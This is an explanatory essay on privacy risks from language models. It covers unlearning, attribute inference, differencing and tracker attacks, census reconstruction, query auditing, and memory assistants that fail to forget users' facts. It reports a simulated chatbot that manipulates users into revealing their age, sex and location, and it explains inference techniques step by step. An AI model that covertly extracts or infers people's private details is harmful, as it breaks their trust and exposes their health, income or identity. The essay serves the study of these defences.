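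Choi and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and a smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini, mainly by measuring how often the model ranked the correct answer first. After Llama had unlearned single facts with negative preference optimisation, this share fell from 99.2% to 66.8% on direct questions, but only from 98.1% to 90.0% on multi-hop questions that relied on those facts. MUNCH reduced that 90.0% to 7.4%, but it also reduced the share on multi-hop questions that the model was supposed to answer, from 95.4% to 86.2%. Across both models and three unlearning methods, the drop on these questions was between 9 and 15 percentage points.

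MUNCH is a filter, as Choi and colleagues largely concede when they write that it does not erase multi-hop knowledge from the model. The operator has to keep the original model, which still contains the fact of Tennick's illness, and in practice a list of the facts to forget. A refusal can also reveal the secret, as ChatGPT's error message can. MUNCH does not stop a user from asking for the supporting facts one by one if nobody has listed those facts as secrets.

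### Holding the neighbours in place

Another approach changes the training so that the model forgets the target fact more thoroughly but keeps the facts around it. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) introduce NEDS, a method that applies negative preference optimisation to the target fact while training the model to keep answering questions about up to ten related facts. Their benchmark, also called GONE, tests for the suppressed fact with direct questions, reversed questions and chains of up to three hops. They score forgetting as one minus the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

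| Llama-3-8B on GONE | Direct | Reverse | Multi-hop | Correct on unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |

NEDS removed every trace of the correct answer from the model's responses to direct and multi-hop questions, with little loss of unrelated facts compared with the original model. The model still sometimes correctly answered reverse questions, which give the answer and ask for the subject. On a Mistral model, reverse questions scored 0.562 with NEDS, lower than the 0.730 with ordinary negative preference optimisation.

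The facts in the last column concern the same subject as the target, but Dahal and colleagues chose them to be more than three links away from the suppressed answer, so the column is weak evidence about whether closely connected facts were harmed. With NEDS, the model also never refused a question, so when it did not give the right answer, it presumably gave a wrong one. That would be a poor result for a person who had complained about false statements.

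Dahal and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well for isolated private facts, because it relies on the facts around the target. They expect most people, even obscure ones, to have enough surrounding facts, such as an employer and a home town. Tennick has both, but neither has much to do with her illness.

### Removing the supporting facts

The most direct reply is to find the routes to the target and break them. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, search for chains of facts in the model that connect the two ends of the target. They ask the model what it knows about each person or thing along the way, and also examine its internal activations for names that it doesn't mention. A second model discards chains that don't support the target. The software then chooses the set of facts *C* that breaks every remaining chain at the lowest total cost:

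$$C^* = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} c(t)$$

The weight *c(t)* of a fact is the model's confidence in it, on the assumption that firmly held facts are more worth keeping. Computer scientists call the set of facts that blocks every route with the lowest total weight a minimum cut. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 for Tennick's marriage, 0.6 for Tomas's father, 0.7 for Tomas's sister and 0.4 for Ida's mother. The minimum cut through the husband and sister routes removes Tomas's father and Ida's mother, for a total of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. The fact in the mother route has to be removed in any case.

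Both of the facts in that cut are about Tennick's children, who made no request to the developer. A user who asked who Ida Wray's mother is would no longer get an answer. Choosing facts by confidence may also remove more facts about obscure people, since models tend to have lower confidence in those facts.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 100 relationships from the Harry Potter novels. The table shows two of their five unlearning methods on Qwen3.5-27B. The forgetting score measures how much unlearning weakened the supporting chains, up to a maximum of 1. "Neighbours" is the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer stayed the same after unlearning. The second method also trains the model on facts it should keep.

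| What the model had to forget | Gradient ascent: forgetting | Gradient ascent: neighbours | Negative preference: forgetting | Negative preference: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 targets | 0.799 | 88.5% | 0.555 | 94.8% |
| Targets and minimum cut (236 facts) | 0.926 | 74.5% | 0.883 | 89.1% |
| Targets and all supporting facts (616 facts) | 0.963 | 70.7% | 0.947 | 61.3% |

The minimum cut achieved most of the forgetting with far fewer deletions. On a second model, Gemma4-31B, removing all the supporting facts by gradient ascent destroyed the model's answers about neighbouring facts and its score on a general reasoning test. With the minimum cut, 90.5% of those answers stayed the same.

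Some of the improvement came from more training. When Wang and colleagues also enlarged the set of targets-only examples to 236, the scores in the first row rose to 0.871 and 0.716, about halfway to the minimum cut's scores. The share of unchanged neighbours also leaves out the supporting facts, so the 136 facts removed on purpose don't count as losses. Some of those facts would be about other people, like Ida's mother.

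The method also weakened as the list of targets grew. The forgetting score on Qwen, averaged over the five methods, fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suspect that their search missed more of the chains for the additional targets. A developer who received removal requests at the rate Google does would pass 200 targets within a few hours.

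## Inferring facts that no record states

Even if a developer removed Nora Tennick's illness from a model, along with every chain of stored facts that leads to it, the model might still infer the illness. Someone would only have to paste a dozen of Nell Garrow's tide columns into a chatbot and ask about the writer's health. If the columns mention mornings at the hospital and where to find public toilets, the model may suggest Crohn's disease, even though no column names it.

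Attribute inference means deducing a fact about a person that no available text states. Usually, a user supplies text by or about someone, and the model deduces the person's home town, age, job, income or health from cues. In an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), a commuter complains online about waiting to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where that manoeuvre is common. Often the model has to combine several weak cues. In an example from *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), a roundabout and a mall suggest the Gulf region, and an "Industrial Area" and the price of karak, a spiced tea, then narrow it down to Qatar.

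An entity key does not prevent these inferences, because the text need not contain the name and the model does not look anything up under it. Unlearning has no stored facts about the person to delete, because the user supplies those facts and the model adds general knowledge. A developer would have to remove what the model knows about Melbourne's traffic to prevent the Melbourne guess, and what it knows about Crohn's disease, which patients need, to protect Tennick.

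### 520 Reddit profiles

Staab and colleagues ran the first large test in 2023. They collected 5,814 comments that 520 Reddit users wrote between 2012 and early 2016. Two of the researchers spent a week reading the comments and recording what they could infer about eight attributes of each user. They scored each label from 1 to 5 for certainty and for difficulty. They could use a search engine for the hardest labels, and they could always see which Reddit community a comment came from. The models saw only the comments and their dates.

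The researchers tested nine models on the 1,066 labels with a certainty of at least 3. GPT-4 did best, matching the label with its first guess 85.5% of the time and with one of its first three guesses 95.2% of the time.

| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Current location | 232 | 86.2% |
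| Age (an exact guess could be five years off) | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

GPT-4 processed all the profiles in less than half an hour for about $20. The two labellers took 112 hours, which Staab and colleagues valued at about $2,250. Even with the now outdated models of 2023, the difference in cost was large enough that someone could profile thousands of strangers instead of one.

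To check that GPT-4 had not memorised the comments, the researchers gave models the beginnings of 720 longer comments and asked for the rest. The close matches were web addresses, well-known jokes and similar text that appears in many places. So GPT-4 apparently inferred the correct answers, and deleting the comments from the training data would not have prevented that.

Staab and colleagues then removed the obvious clues with a commercial anonymisation tool from Microsoft, which replaced names, places, organisations, dates, ages and numbers with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. The next table covers the five attributes the tool was meant to hide, sorted by how hard the labellers had found them to infer.

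| Difficulty | Labels | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 187 | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 174 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 95 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 38 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 13 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Overall, accuracy on these labels fell from 81% to 54%. The tool worked best when the writer had more or less stated the attribute, and less well when the clue was a turn of phrase or a local habit. At the hardest level, the drop was one answer out of thirteen, which is too little to support much of a conclusion. Better methods rewrite the text instead of masking words in it.

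### What the 85% leaves out

GPT-4's 85% accuracy applies only to the attributes that the human labellers were confident about. The 520 users had eight attributes each, or 4,160 in total, and the labellers were confident about 1,066 of them. GPT-4 got about 911 of those right, which is 22% of the full 4,160. It may have guessed some of the others correctly too, but nobody could check, because the labels exist only where a human reader could see an answer.

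The labels are also the researchers' judgements, and the Reddit users never confirmed them. When the two researchers labelled the same profiles and were both confident, they agreed on 222 of 246 attributes, so their judgements are at least consistent.

The users were not typical either. Staab and colleagues took comments only from 381 communities that were likely to contain personal attributes. Many of these communities were devoted to a city or a state, and people posting in them tend to mention the place by name. About a quarter of all labels had the lowest difficulty score. In the sample comment for that level, the writer explicitly mentions a master's degree, so identifying their education takes hardly any inference.

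Using invented people avoids some of these problems, since their creator knows the truth about them. SynthPAI, the dataset behind *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024), contains about 7,800 comments by 300 synthetic users. According to *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), the dataset's makers gave language models invented profiles, had them talk to each other in the style of a forum, removed explicit clues, and labelled what remained with a model's help. The posts are much shorter than real Reddit posts, and there are fewer per user. The 700 labels again cover less than a third of the 2,400 possible attributes. Language models may also pick up hints planted by another model more easily than hints a person drops by accident.

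### Two cues and a base rate

How much a cue reveals depends on the attribute's base rate, which is how common it is to begin with. Suppose one person in 400 has Crohn's disease, and Nell Garrow's columns contain two cues. She plans her coastal walks around public toilets, and she spends a morning in hospital every eight weeks. The table uses invented figures for how many people would mention such things.

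| Cue | People with Crohn's | Everyone else | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans walks around toilets | 40% | 2% | 20 |
| Hospital every eight weeks | 15% | 0.3% | 50 |

The likelihood ratio is the first percentage divided by the second. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio for each cue. With *H* for "has Crohn's disease" and *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> for the cues,

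$$\frac{P(H \mid c_1, c_2)}{P(\neg H \mid c_1, c_2)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(c_1 \mid H)}{P(c_1 \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(c_2 \mid H)}{P(c_2 \mid \neg H)} = \frac{1}{399} \times 20 \times 50 \approx 2.5$$

Odds of 2.5 to 1 equal a probability of about 71%. The toilets alone would have raised the probability from 0.25% to only 5%, and the hospital visits alone to 11%.

This calculation assumes that the cues are independent both among people with Crohn's and among people without it, and they probably aren't. People with other bowel diseases also look for toilets and go to hospital regularly. If 3% of the people without Crohn's who plan their walks this way also have regular hospital appointments, the second ratio falls from 50 to 5 and the probability falls to 20%. A model that counts related cues as separate evidence will be far too confident.

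### A guess about a group

The base rate and the ratios describe groups, and a statistician could estimate them from other patients without having heard of Tennick. Cynthia Dwork and nine other specialists in privacy and cryptography argued in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) that using such knowledge is legitimate. If studies show that smoking causes cancer, anyone who knows that Mr S smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk, but the studies did not violate his privacy. Dwork and her colleagues were answering a paper that had used census data to predict voters' ethnicity from their surnames and addresses. They pointed out that such a prediction changes when the voter moves house, so it concerns names and places rather than the voter.

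*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that if we measure privacy loss by comparing what someone could learn about a person before and after a data release, every general discovery counts as a privacy violation, including the one about smoking.

The argument is a sound defence of the people who publish statistics, but it helps Tennick much less. Medical research supplied the ratios and her own columns supplied the cues, and only the two together raise the probability from one in 400 to something an employer might act on. The model's developers may have done nothing wrong to her, but a colleague can still use a chatbot to find out what she has kept to herself.

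Comparing different people from the same group can separate the two kinds of guess. A model given only the fact that somebody is a harbour pilot would probably guess "male" for any pilot. That guess would be right about most pilots and wrong about Tennick, and it uses no information about the individual beyond the job. The guess about her illness relies on her columns, so it would change if the columns came from another pilot.

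For the same reason, accuracy means little without the base rate. Someone who answered "no Crohn's disease" for everybody would be right 99.75% of the time. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022), which studied ordinary databases, always guessing the most common value did better than three published attacks in three of four settings. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (2023) avoids this problem by giving the target's record a random value for the secret attribute before the test, so that knowledge of the group cannot help. Researchers can't do that with what real people have written, because assigning a writer a random home town would not change the comments to match.

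Staab and colleagues compared GPT-4's guesses about Reddit users with those of human readers, but not with the score from always giving the most common answer. They also tested GPT-4 on tweets from a 2018 competition in which half the authors were men and half were women. It gave the right sex for 90.2% of 1,900 authors, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The competition's organisers had supplied the labels, so this result doesn't depend on what the researchers could guess.

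### What chat histories give away

People tell chatbots a great deal, so old conversations are an obvious source for inferring personal facts. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, obtained the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The users had also reported their own age, gender and country, so the study did not have to rely on human guesses for these facts. The researchers removed messages in which users stated them and asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to infer them from the rest.

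They report weighted F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Their figures for each group also imply the plain accuracy, which is easier to compare with the base rate.

| Attribute | Model's accuracy | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 76% | 66% |
| Age bracket | 52% | 40% |

Compared with the base rate, only the country result is striking. It is also stronger than that comparison suggests, because the model could name any country in the world, while always answering "India" works only for someone who knows who took part. However, the filter targeted statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, so clues to a person's country, such as a question about restaurants in Lagos, could have remained. Brazilians also revealed their country by writing in Portuguese.

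For gender, the model scored ten points higher than always guessing "male". For at least half of the users whose gender it identified correctly, it needed only the first 5% of their history, the shortest extract the researchers tried.

Many assistants now keep notes on their users between conversations. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) measured how this memory affects what can be inferred about users over 80 sessions. Claude Sonnet 5 simulated 300 users, each with 24 attributes taken from American census records. A model that later read the full record of the sessions inferred more attributes correctly when the assistant could consult its notes than when the assistant could not, and the gap generally grew over time.

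Using its notes, the assistant brought up something from an earlier session in 38% of its replies, often as an assumption, and users confirmed it or let it pass. In this way, a vague hint in one session became a definite fact a few sessions later. Simulated users may be more obliging than real ones, but all eight people in a small trial also revealed more when the memory was on, even though the researchers had told them not to state any of the attributes.

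Declining to answer didn't help users hide a disability. Users with a disability refused to discuss the subject 12 percentage points more often than others, and after a refusal the model's next guess shifted towards disability. The refusal itself revealed information about the user, much as ChatGPT's error message did.

An assistant can also reveal private facts about its user to outsiders. *InferPriv* (2026) tests this by giving a second model only a message an assistant wrote for someone and allowing it three guesses at the private attribute behind the message. If Tennick's assistant asked a restaurant for a table near the toilets and a meal without seeds or raw vegetables, the restaurant might infer that Tennick has a bowel condition.

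A chatbot's operator could go further and have the chatbot steer conversations to draw out personal details. Staab and colleagues simulated this with GPT-4 playing both the chatbot and the users. The chatbot chatted pleasantly while trying to learn each user's age, sex and place of residence. Over 224 conversations, it got 59% of these details right, although the simulated users had instructions not to reveal them.

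### Confident and wrong

The errors in Zaman and Garimella's study followed a pattern. The model mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, recognised none of the 59 users aged 45 or over as being that old, and identified only 53% of the Pakistanis. Its written explanations show that these errors came from associating technical questions with men and Western countries, fluent English with the United States, and current interests with youth. As a result, users lose their privacy if they fit these assumptions and are described falsely if they don't.

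Some of what models conclude about people has no basis. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave twelve models three facts about a user and asked for things like a birthday gift or a description of the user's flat. Another model judged 143,616 of the resulting claims about users and classed between 35% and 49% of each model's claims as stereotypes or inventions. The rate ranged from 27% for the most concrete task to 59% for the most imaginative. A model asked to describe a flat it knows nothing about can hardly avoid inventing something, so the overall rates overstate how often a model would make such claims unprompted.

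These invented claims matter more if the system stores them. In an eight-round follow-up, the five models that accumulated claims fastest removed at most 5% of their earlier ones. This result is only suggestive, because the trial used just two fictional users and told the models to preserve the claims they already had.

A wrong inference can harm a person as much as a right one. If a chatbot interprets the hospital mornings in Nell Garrow's columns as treatment for alcoholism, and the colleague who asked believes it, Tennick can correct the colleague only by explaining what the appointments are for. Kaneko and colleagues found the same problem in stored memories, where correcting a false value means disclosing the true one. Tennick may also never learn of the guess. The Norwegian man could find the false murder story by typing his name, but no query Tennick types will show her what a colleague's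 chatbot inferred.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) treats inference as central to personalisation as well as a privacy risk. A user who asks for walks near public toilets may be glad if the assistant works out why.

### Is memorisation the wrong worry?

Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue that researchers focus too much on models repeating their training text. They sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy, published at leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, by the kind of incident each addressed.

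| Kind of incident | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The model repeats its training data | 48.4% |
| The provider exposes whole conversations | 43.6% |
| The model infers attributes | 5.8% |
| An assistant leaks its user's chats or documents | 2.0% |
| The model gathers scattered public facts about someone | 0.2% |

They call the fear of models repeating their training data word for word "overrated". Models usually see a text only a few times during training, and they generally need many copies to repeat it exactly. Inference doesn't need those copies, because it works on any text a user supplies, including text written after training. The user also needs no skill. In April 2025, people were uploading photographs of dim bars and street corners to ChatGPT for fun, and it often named the place correctly.

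The count supports the argument less well than it appears to in the table. It starts years before chatbots were widely used, so many of the papers could not have studied what chatbots infer. The first category includes all work on unlearning, and most of the second concerns encryption and training on users' own devices. A count of papers also measures attention rather than which incidents hurt the most people.

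Mireshghallah and Li make an exception for later training on smaller datasets, which often contain users' own data. They report that memorisation can then rise from at most 5% to between 60% and 75%. Other researchers take memorisation from the original training more seriously than they do. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes it as an intrinsic property of large models and says that models may be more likely to reproduce certain passages, including rare or unique ones. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) points out that a model can retain a link between a person and a fact even if it cannot recite the source sentence, and that such links may remain recoverable after direct questions stop revealing them.

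The forum post about Tennick's illness probably appeared only once in the training data, so the model is unlikely to quote it. But the model can reveal her illness without quoting the post if it has learned to connect the harbour pilot with Crohn's disease. Even if it hasn't learned that connection, it may be able to infer it from her own columns.

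## Combining answers that are harmless one at a time

Someone may be able to learn what Nora Tennick keeps private by combining a few answers that each disclose almost nothing about her, even without a revealing text or question. Privacy researchers call this aggregation.

A filter that checks only the current question and draft answer cannot detect when a user is combining answers, because its decision doesn't depend on what the user asked earlier. If two questions are harmful only together, the filter must either allow both or block a harmless question for everyone who asks it.

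### Two averages and one salary

Suppose twelve people work at Garrowport harbour, and the harbour office has a chatbot that can read the payroll. The chatbot gives average salaries for groups but never one person's salary. A colleague asks for the average salary of the whole staff, which is £41,000, and then for the average of everyone except the pilot, which is £39,000. The twelve people earn 12 × 41,000 = £492,000 in total, and the eleven earn 11 × 39,000 = £429,000. The difference, £63,000, is the salary of the pilot, Tennick.

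This is called differencing. Her name appears in neither question, and each answer describes at least eleven people. The same subtraction works for counts. If one member of staff has Crohn's disease, and none of the staff other than the pilot has it, then Tennick does. Rounding the averages to the nearest £1,000 would help. Each average could then be off by up to £500, and the totals by up to £6,000 and £5,500, so the colleague would learn only that she earns between £51,500 and £74,500.

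The operator could refuse questions about very small groups. It would also have to refuse questions about groups that include nearly everyone, since subtracting one of these from the whole leaves a very small group. With *n* people and a minimum group size of *k*, the system would answer only questions about groups of between *k* and *n* − *k* people. With *k* = 2, this rule would block both of the colleague's questions about the harbour staff.

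*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that such limits almost never protect a database. Its example is an invented college with twelve staff, including Dodd, the only female professor of computer science. With *k* = 2 again, the system gives the total salary of the five women on the staff, $90,000, and of the four women who are not computer science professors, $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

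The group of four women is a tracker, a permitted group that lets the questioner work out the answer to a forbidden question. This one works only for Dodd. A general tracker *T* works for everyone in the database, and any group of between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* people will do. If *q* is the total salary of a group, and *C* is a group too small to ask about, then

$$q(C) = q(C \cup T) + q(C \cup \bar{T}) - q(T) - q(\bar{T})$$

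The sign ∪ joins two groups, and the bar means everyone outside *T*. The first two terms count the members of *C* twice and everyone else once. Subtracting everyone once leaves each member of *C* counted once. The table uses the men on the staff as the tracker to find Dodd's salary.

| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Men, plus female computer science professors | 8 | $119,000 |
| Women, plus female computer science professors | 5 | $90,000 |
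| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |

The result is 119,000 + 90,000 − 104,000 − 90,000 = $15,000. Denning and colleagues found that nearly every database has a general tracker, which is usually easy to find. Size limits strict enough to make the database safe would also make it useless.

A tracker helps only a questioner who can single the person out. The college has two women in computer science, so someone who knew only Dodd's sex and department could not isolate her salary. The description "the pilot" is enough to single out Tennick.

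### Reconstructing everyone's secrets

Rounding hid most of Tennick's salary, but Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that approximate answers are not a general solution if the questioner can ask enough questions. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the proof for a database of *n* people who each have a secret "yes" or "no". The questioner knows the other facts about these people and asks how many members of a group have a "yes". Each answer may be wrong by up to α*n*.

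Suppose the questioner asks about every possible group, which takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> questions, and then picks any list of secrets that fits every answer to within the allowed error of α*n*. That list is wrong about at most 4α*n* people. If each answer is off by at most 5% of *n*, at least 80% of the secrets on the list are correct.

One of the questions was about exactly those people whose secret is "yes" but who are marked "no" on the list. The true count for that question is the number of these people, and the count from the list is zero. Both counts are within α*n* of the answer that the questioner received, so there are at most 2α*n* such people. The same argument applies to people wrongly marked "yes", so the list is wrong about at most 4α*n* people in total.

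Asking about every group is feasible for twelve people (4,096 questions) but not for a hundred (about 10<sup>30</sup>). Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs only a number of random questions proportional to the number of people, *n*, and ordinary optimisation software can then find the list. This attack requires the errors in the answers to be well below √*n*. In a database of 10,000 people, each answer must be off by well under 100 people, or 1%.

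Answering from a random half of the records would defeat this attack, because it produces errors of about that size. But the answers could still reveal everything about the people in that half, so preventing reconstruction is not enough to protect privacy.

None of these questions can name anyone, so a name filter would have nothing to match. Cohen and colleagues stress that the questions apply in the same way to everyone in the database and distinguish people only by their data.

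### The dispute over the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau tested this kind of attack on its own publications. Before publishing more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, it swapped some households' records between areas to protect their privacy. Many of the statistics were for single census blocks, the smallest areas on its maps. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to rebuild the individual records behind them.

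For the smallest blocks, a person can combine the tables without software. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table showed that this person was white, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. No single table contained the whole description. For larger blocks, the researchers used a program to search for a set of records that fitted every table.

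When ages were sorted into 38 groups, only one set of records fitted the published tables in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Anyone can verify this from those tables alone. Without two of the 34 sets of tables, the number of people in such blocks fell to 83 million, so adding those two sets to the other 32 exposed another 14 million records.

These records had no names, so the Bureau added them by matching the records with lists of names and addresses. Critics have mainly disputed this step. In *Escalation of Commitment*, Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024) report that the Bureau had claimed to identify over 75% of the population by matching people on block, sex and age. But only 17.4% of people were the only one of their sex and age group in their block, and the other matches were partly random. If ten white, non-Hispanic women of similar age live in one block, any of their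 names fits any of the ten records, and the race will be right whichever name is chosen.

Guesses can also be accurate without any reconstruction. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, calculated that assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be correct for 77.8% of people. A high overall success rate for reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the tables disclosed anything about individuals.

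The Bureau's later paper largely answers this objection by looking at the 3.4 million people in exactly rebuilt blocks whose race and ethnicity differ from their block's most common combination. Guessing that combination is always wrong for them, but Abowd and colleagues inferred the right one with 95% accuracy. These people make up about 1% of the population, far fewer than the earlier claim implied, but they are also the most likely to be harmed.

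Muralidhar and Ruggles also point out that rebuilding the records for over 90% of the population takes only a few published tables and simple arithmetic. They use this to reject the Bureau's claim that better technology had created the danger. This fairly challenges the Bureau's reasons, but Abowd and colleagues reply that an attack is more worrying if anyone can carry it out. The critics' better argument is that nobody has documented an outsider identifying a real person from these tables. The Bureau also didn't rebuild family relationships, which many people would consider more private than their race.

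For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau added random noise to its statistics using differential privacy, a method that mathematically limits what the results reveal about any one person. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce banned such noise from the Bureau's publications. The order, quoted in Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, makes broader categories the preferred alternative. In *An American privacy emergency*, Dwork (2026) expects the ban to lead to less useful statistics, weaker privacy protection, or both. Census officials have conceded that the ban will prevent them from publishing some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

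### Refusing the question that would complete the picture

A database can also use query auditing, in which a program checks each new question against all earlier questions and answers. It refuses to answer if the new answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal protected information. After giving the average salary of all twelve harbour staff, it would refuse to give the average for eleven of them, because the two averages together reveal the twelfth person's salary.

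A refusal can itself disclose the secret. *Query Auditing*, a university lecture by Shmatikov, gives an example from Nissim with three secret numbers. The questioner asks for their sum, and the auditor allows the answer, 15. The questioner then asks for the largest number, and the auditor refuses. Because the three numbers add up to 15, the largest must be at least 5. If it were more than 5, the answer would not reveal which number it was, so the auditor would have had no reason to refuse. The largest must therefore be 5, which means all three are 5.

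The auditor's refusal revealed the numbers because the auditor checked the true answer before deciding whether to refuse. In *Simulatable auditing*, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed that an auditor should decide using only the earlier questions, their answers and the new question. The questioner has the same information and could predict each refusal, so a refusal reveals nothing new. In the example, three fives are possible, so the auditor would refuse to give the largest number whatever the numbers were. ChatGPT's name filter broke this rule because it stopped a response only when the draft contained a listed name.

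However, the auditor also refuses many harmless questions. Under the strictest version of the rule, it could not answer a question about how many of the harbour staff have Crohn's disease. The answer might be twelve, which would reveal that all of them have it, so the auditor would have to refuse even if the true answer were one. A usable system has to accept some small risk of disclosure.

### Why chatbots are harder to audit

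Auditing theory assumes that each question selects a definite set of records. Chatbot users write free text, so the auditor would have to work out whom each answer concerns and what it implies about them. It would have to link "the harbour pilot", "Nell Garrow" and "Tomas Wray's mother" to the same person. A chatbot's answers can also be false or change from one attempt to the next, so the auditor cannot combine them as if they were exact figures.

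The colleague could also use two accounts and ask for one average from each, and an auditor that checks each account separately would find nothing wrong. The operator could treat all its users as one person, but then a question that a stranger asked last year could cause a refusal today, and the list of forbidden questions would keep growing. If the colleague used chatbots from two companies, neither company would see both questions.

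Even a complete log of every chatbot would not include what the questioner already knows. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) gives newspapers, medical studies and labour statistics as examples of this auxiliary information. If the harbour office printed its total wage bill in an annual report, the colleague would need to ask only for the average pay of the other eleven, and the auditor would have no earlier question to compare that one with.

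### Clues scattered through the training data

A model may also combine clues during training, before anyone asks a question. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 extra training on five tasks in which the examples contained only indirect evidence of a hidden fact. In one task, the examples gave distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. Afterwards, the model could say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it without writing out any reasoning.

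One distance places the city somewhere on a circle. A second narrows the location to at most two points, and a third is usually enough to tell which is correct. No single example gives the location, so a developer who searched the training data for examples identifying the city as Paris would find nothing to remove. The models sometimes inferred a hidden fact after training on the examples but failed to infer it when given the same examples in a prompt. A developer therefore can't rule out this kind of inference by pasting the documents into a chatbot and asking what follows from them.

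However, the effect is not reliable. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and Treutlein and colleagues found that smaller models in particular struggled with complex hidden facts. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested a related ability by training GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots. The model could then identify at least one of the chatbots by name from sample replies. The task resembles naming a person from a description, but the result is modest.

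Both experiments trained a model intensively on a small set of hidden facts. A few forum posts about Tennick, scattered among billions of web pages, would be a much weaker signal, and neither experiment shows that a model would connect them.

### Assistants asked to forget

An assistant that keeps notes on its user can collect enough small facts about one person that combining them is easy. Users sometimes ask the assistant to forget one of these facts. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces BEMULA, a benchmark that tests whether it does.

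Researchers generated 50 dialogues between invented users and an assistant, with an average of 738 turns, and inserted 135 requests to forget something. Each dialogue has a control version in which small talk replaces the requests. A system normally gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it could give that fact in the control version, so it cannot score well by never storing anything. The researchers used 1,742 questions to test six memory systems and a model that had the whole conversation in its prompt.

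The questions include direct ones, which ask for the forgotten fact outright, indirect ones, which ask for it without naming it, and multi-hop ones. The table gives the results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The first three columns of figures show how often the system withheld the forgotten fact, and the last shows how often it remembered facts that nobody had asked it to forget.

| System | Direct | Indirect | Multi-hop | Other facts remembered |
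|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 53.6% | 34.0% | 37.4% | 46.0% |
| LangMem | 40.6% | 30.1% | 27.2% | 74.0% |
| A-MEM | 29.5% | 17.5% | 20.4% | 54.0% |
| SimpleMem | 17.9% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 84.7% |
| Mem0 | 17.0% | 5.8% | 13.6% | 86.7% |
| LightMem | 12.9% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 94.0% |
| Simple retrieval | 12.5% | 8.3% | 7.8% | 64.7% |

The best scores on indirect and multi-hop questions with any of the three models tested were 34.0% and 37.4%. The model that had the whole conversation in its prompt achieved them partly by refusing too much. In 66 of the 81 cases where it failed to give a fact it should have remembered, it said that it didn't have the information.

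Most of the memory systems failed because the request to forget did not change their notes. The simple retrieval system stores every message and looks up the ones closest to each question, so it saved the request as one more message. SimpleMem condenses messages into notes once and never edits them. Xie and colleagues made the requests only in conversation, so their results do not apply to a user who deletes a note by hand.

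The scores also make leaks look more common than they were. A system lost credit for failing to give the fact in the control version as well as for leaking it, so a score of 34% does not mean that the fact leaked in the other 66% of cases. The paper's headline result, that no system passed more than 1.5% of the requests, also depends on a strict rule. To pass a request, a system had to correctly answer every question about it and three about unrelated facts, about fifteen in total. A system that answered 90% of questions correctly, with independent errors, would pass only about a fifth of the requests.

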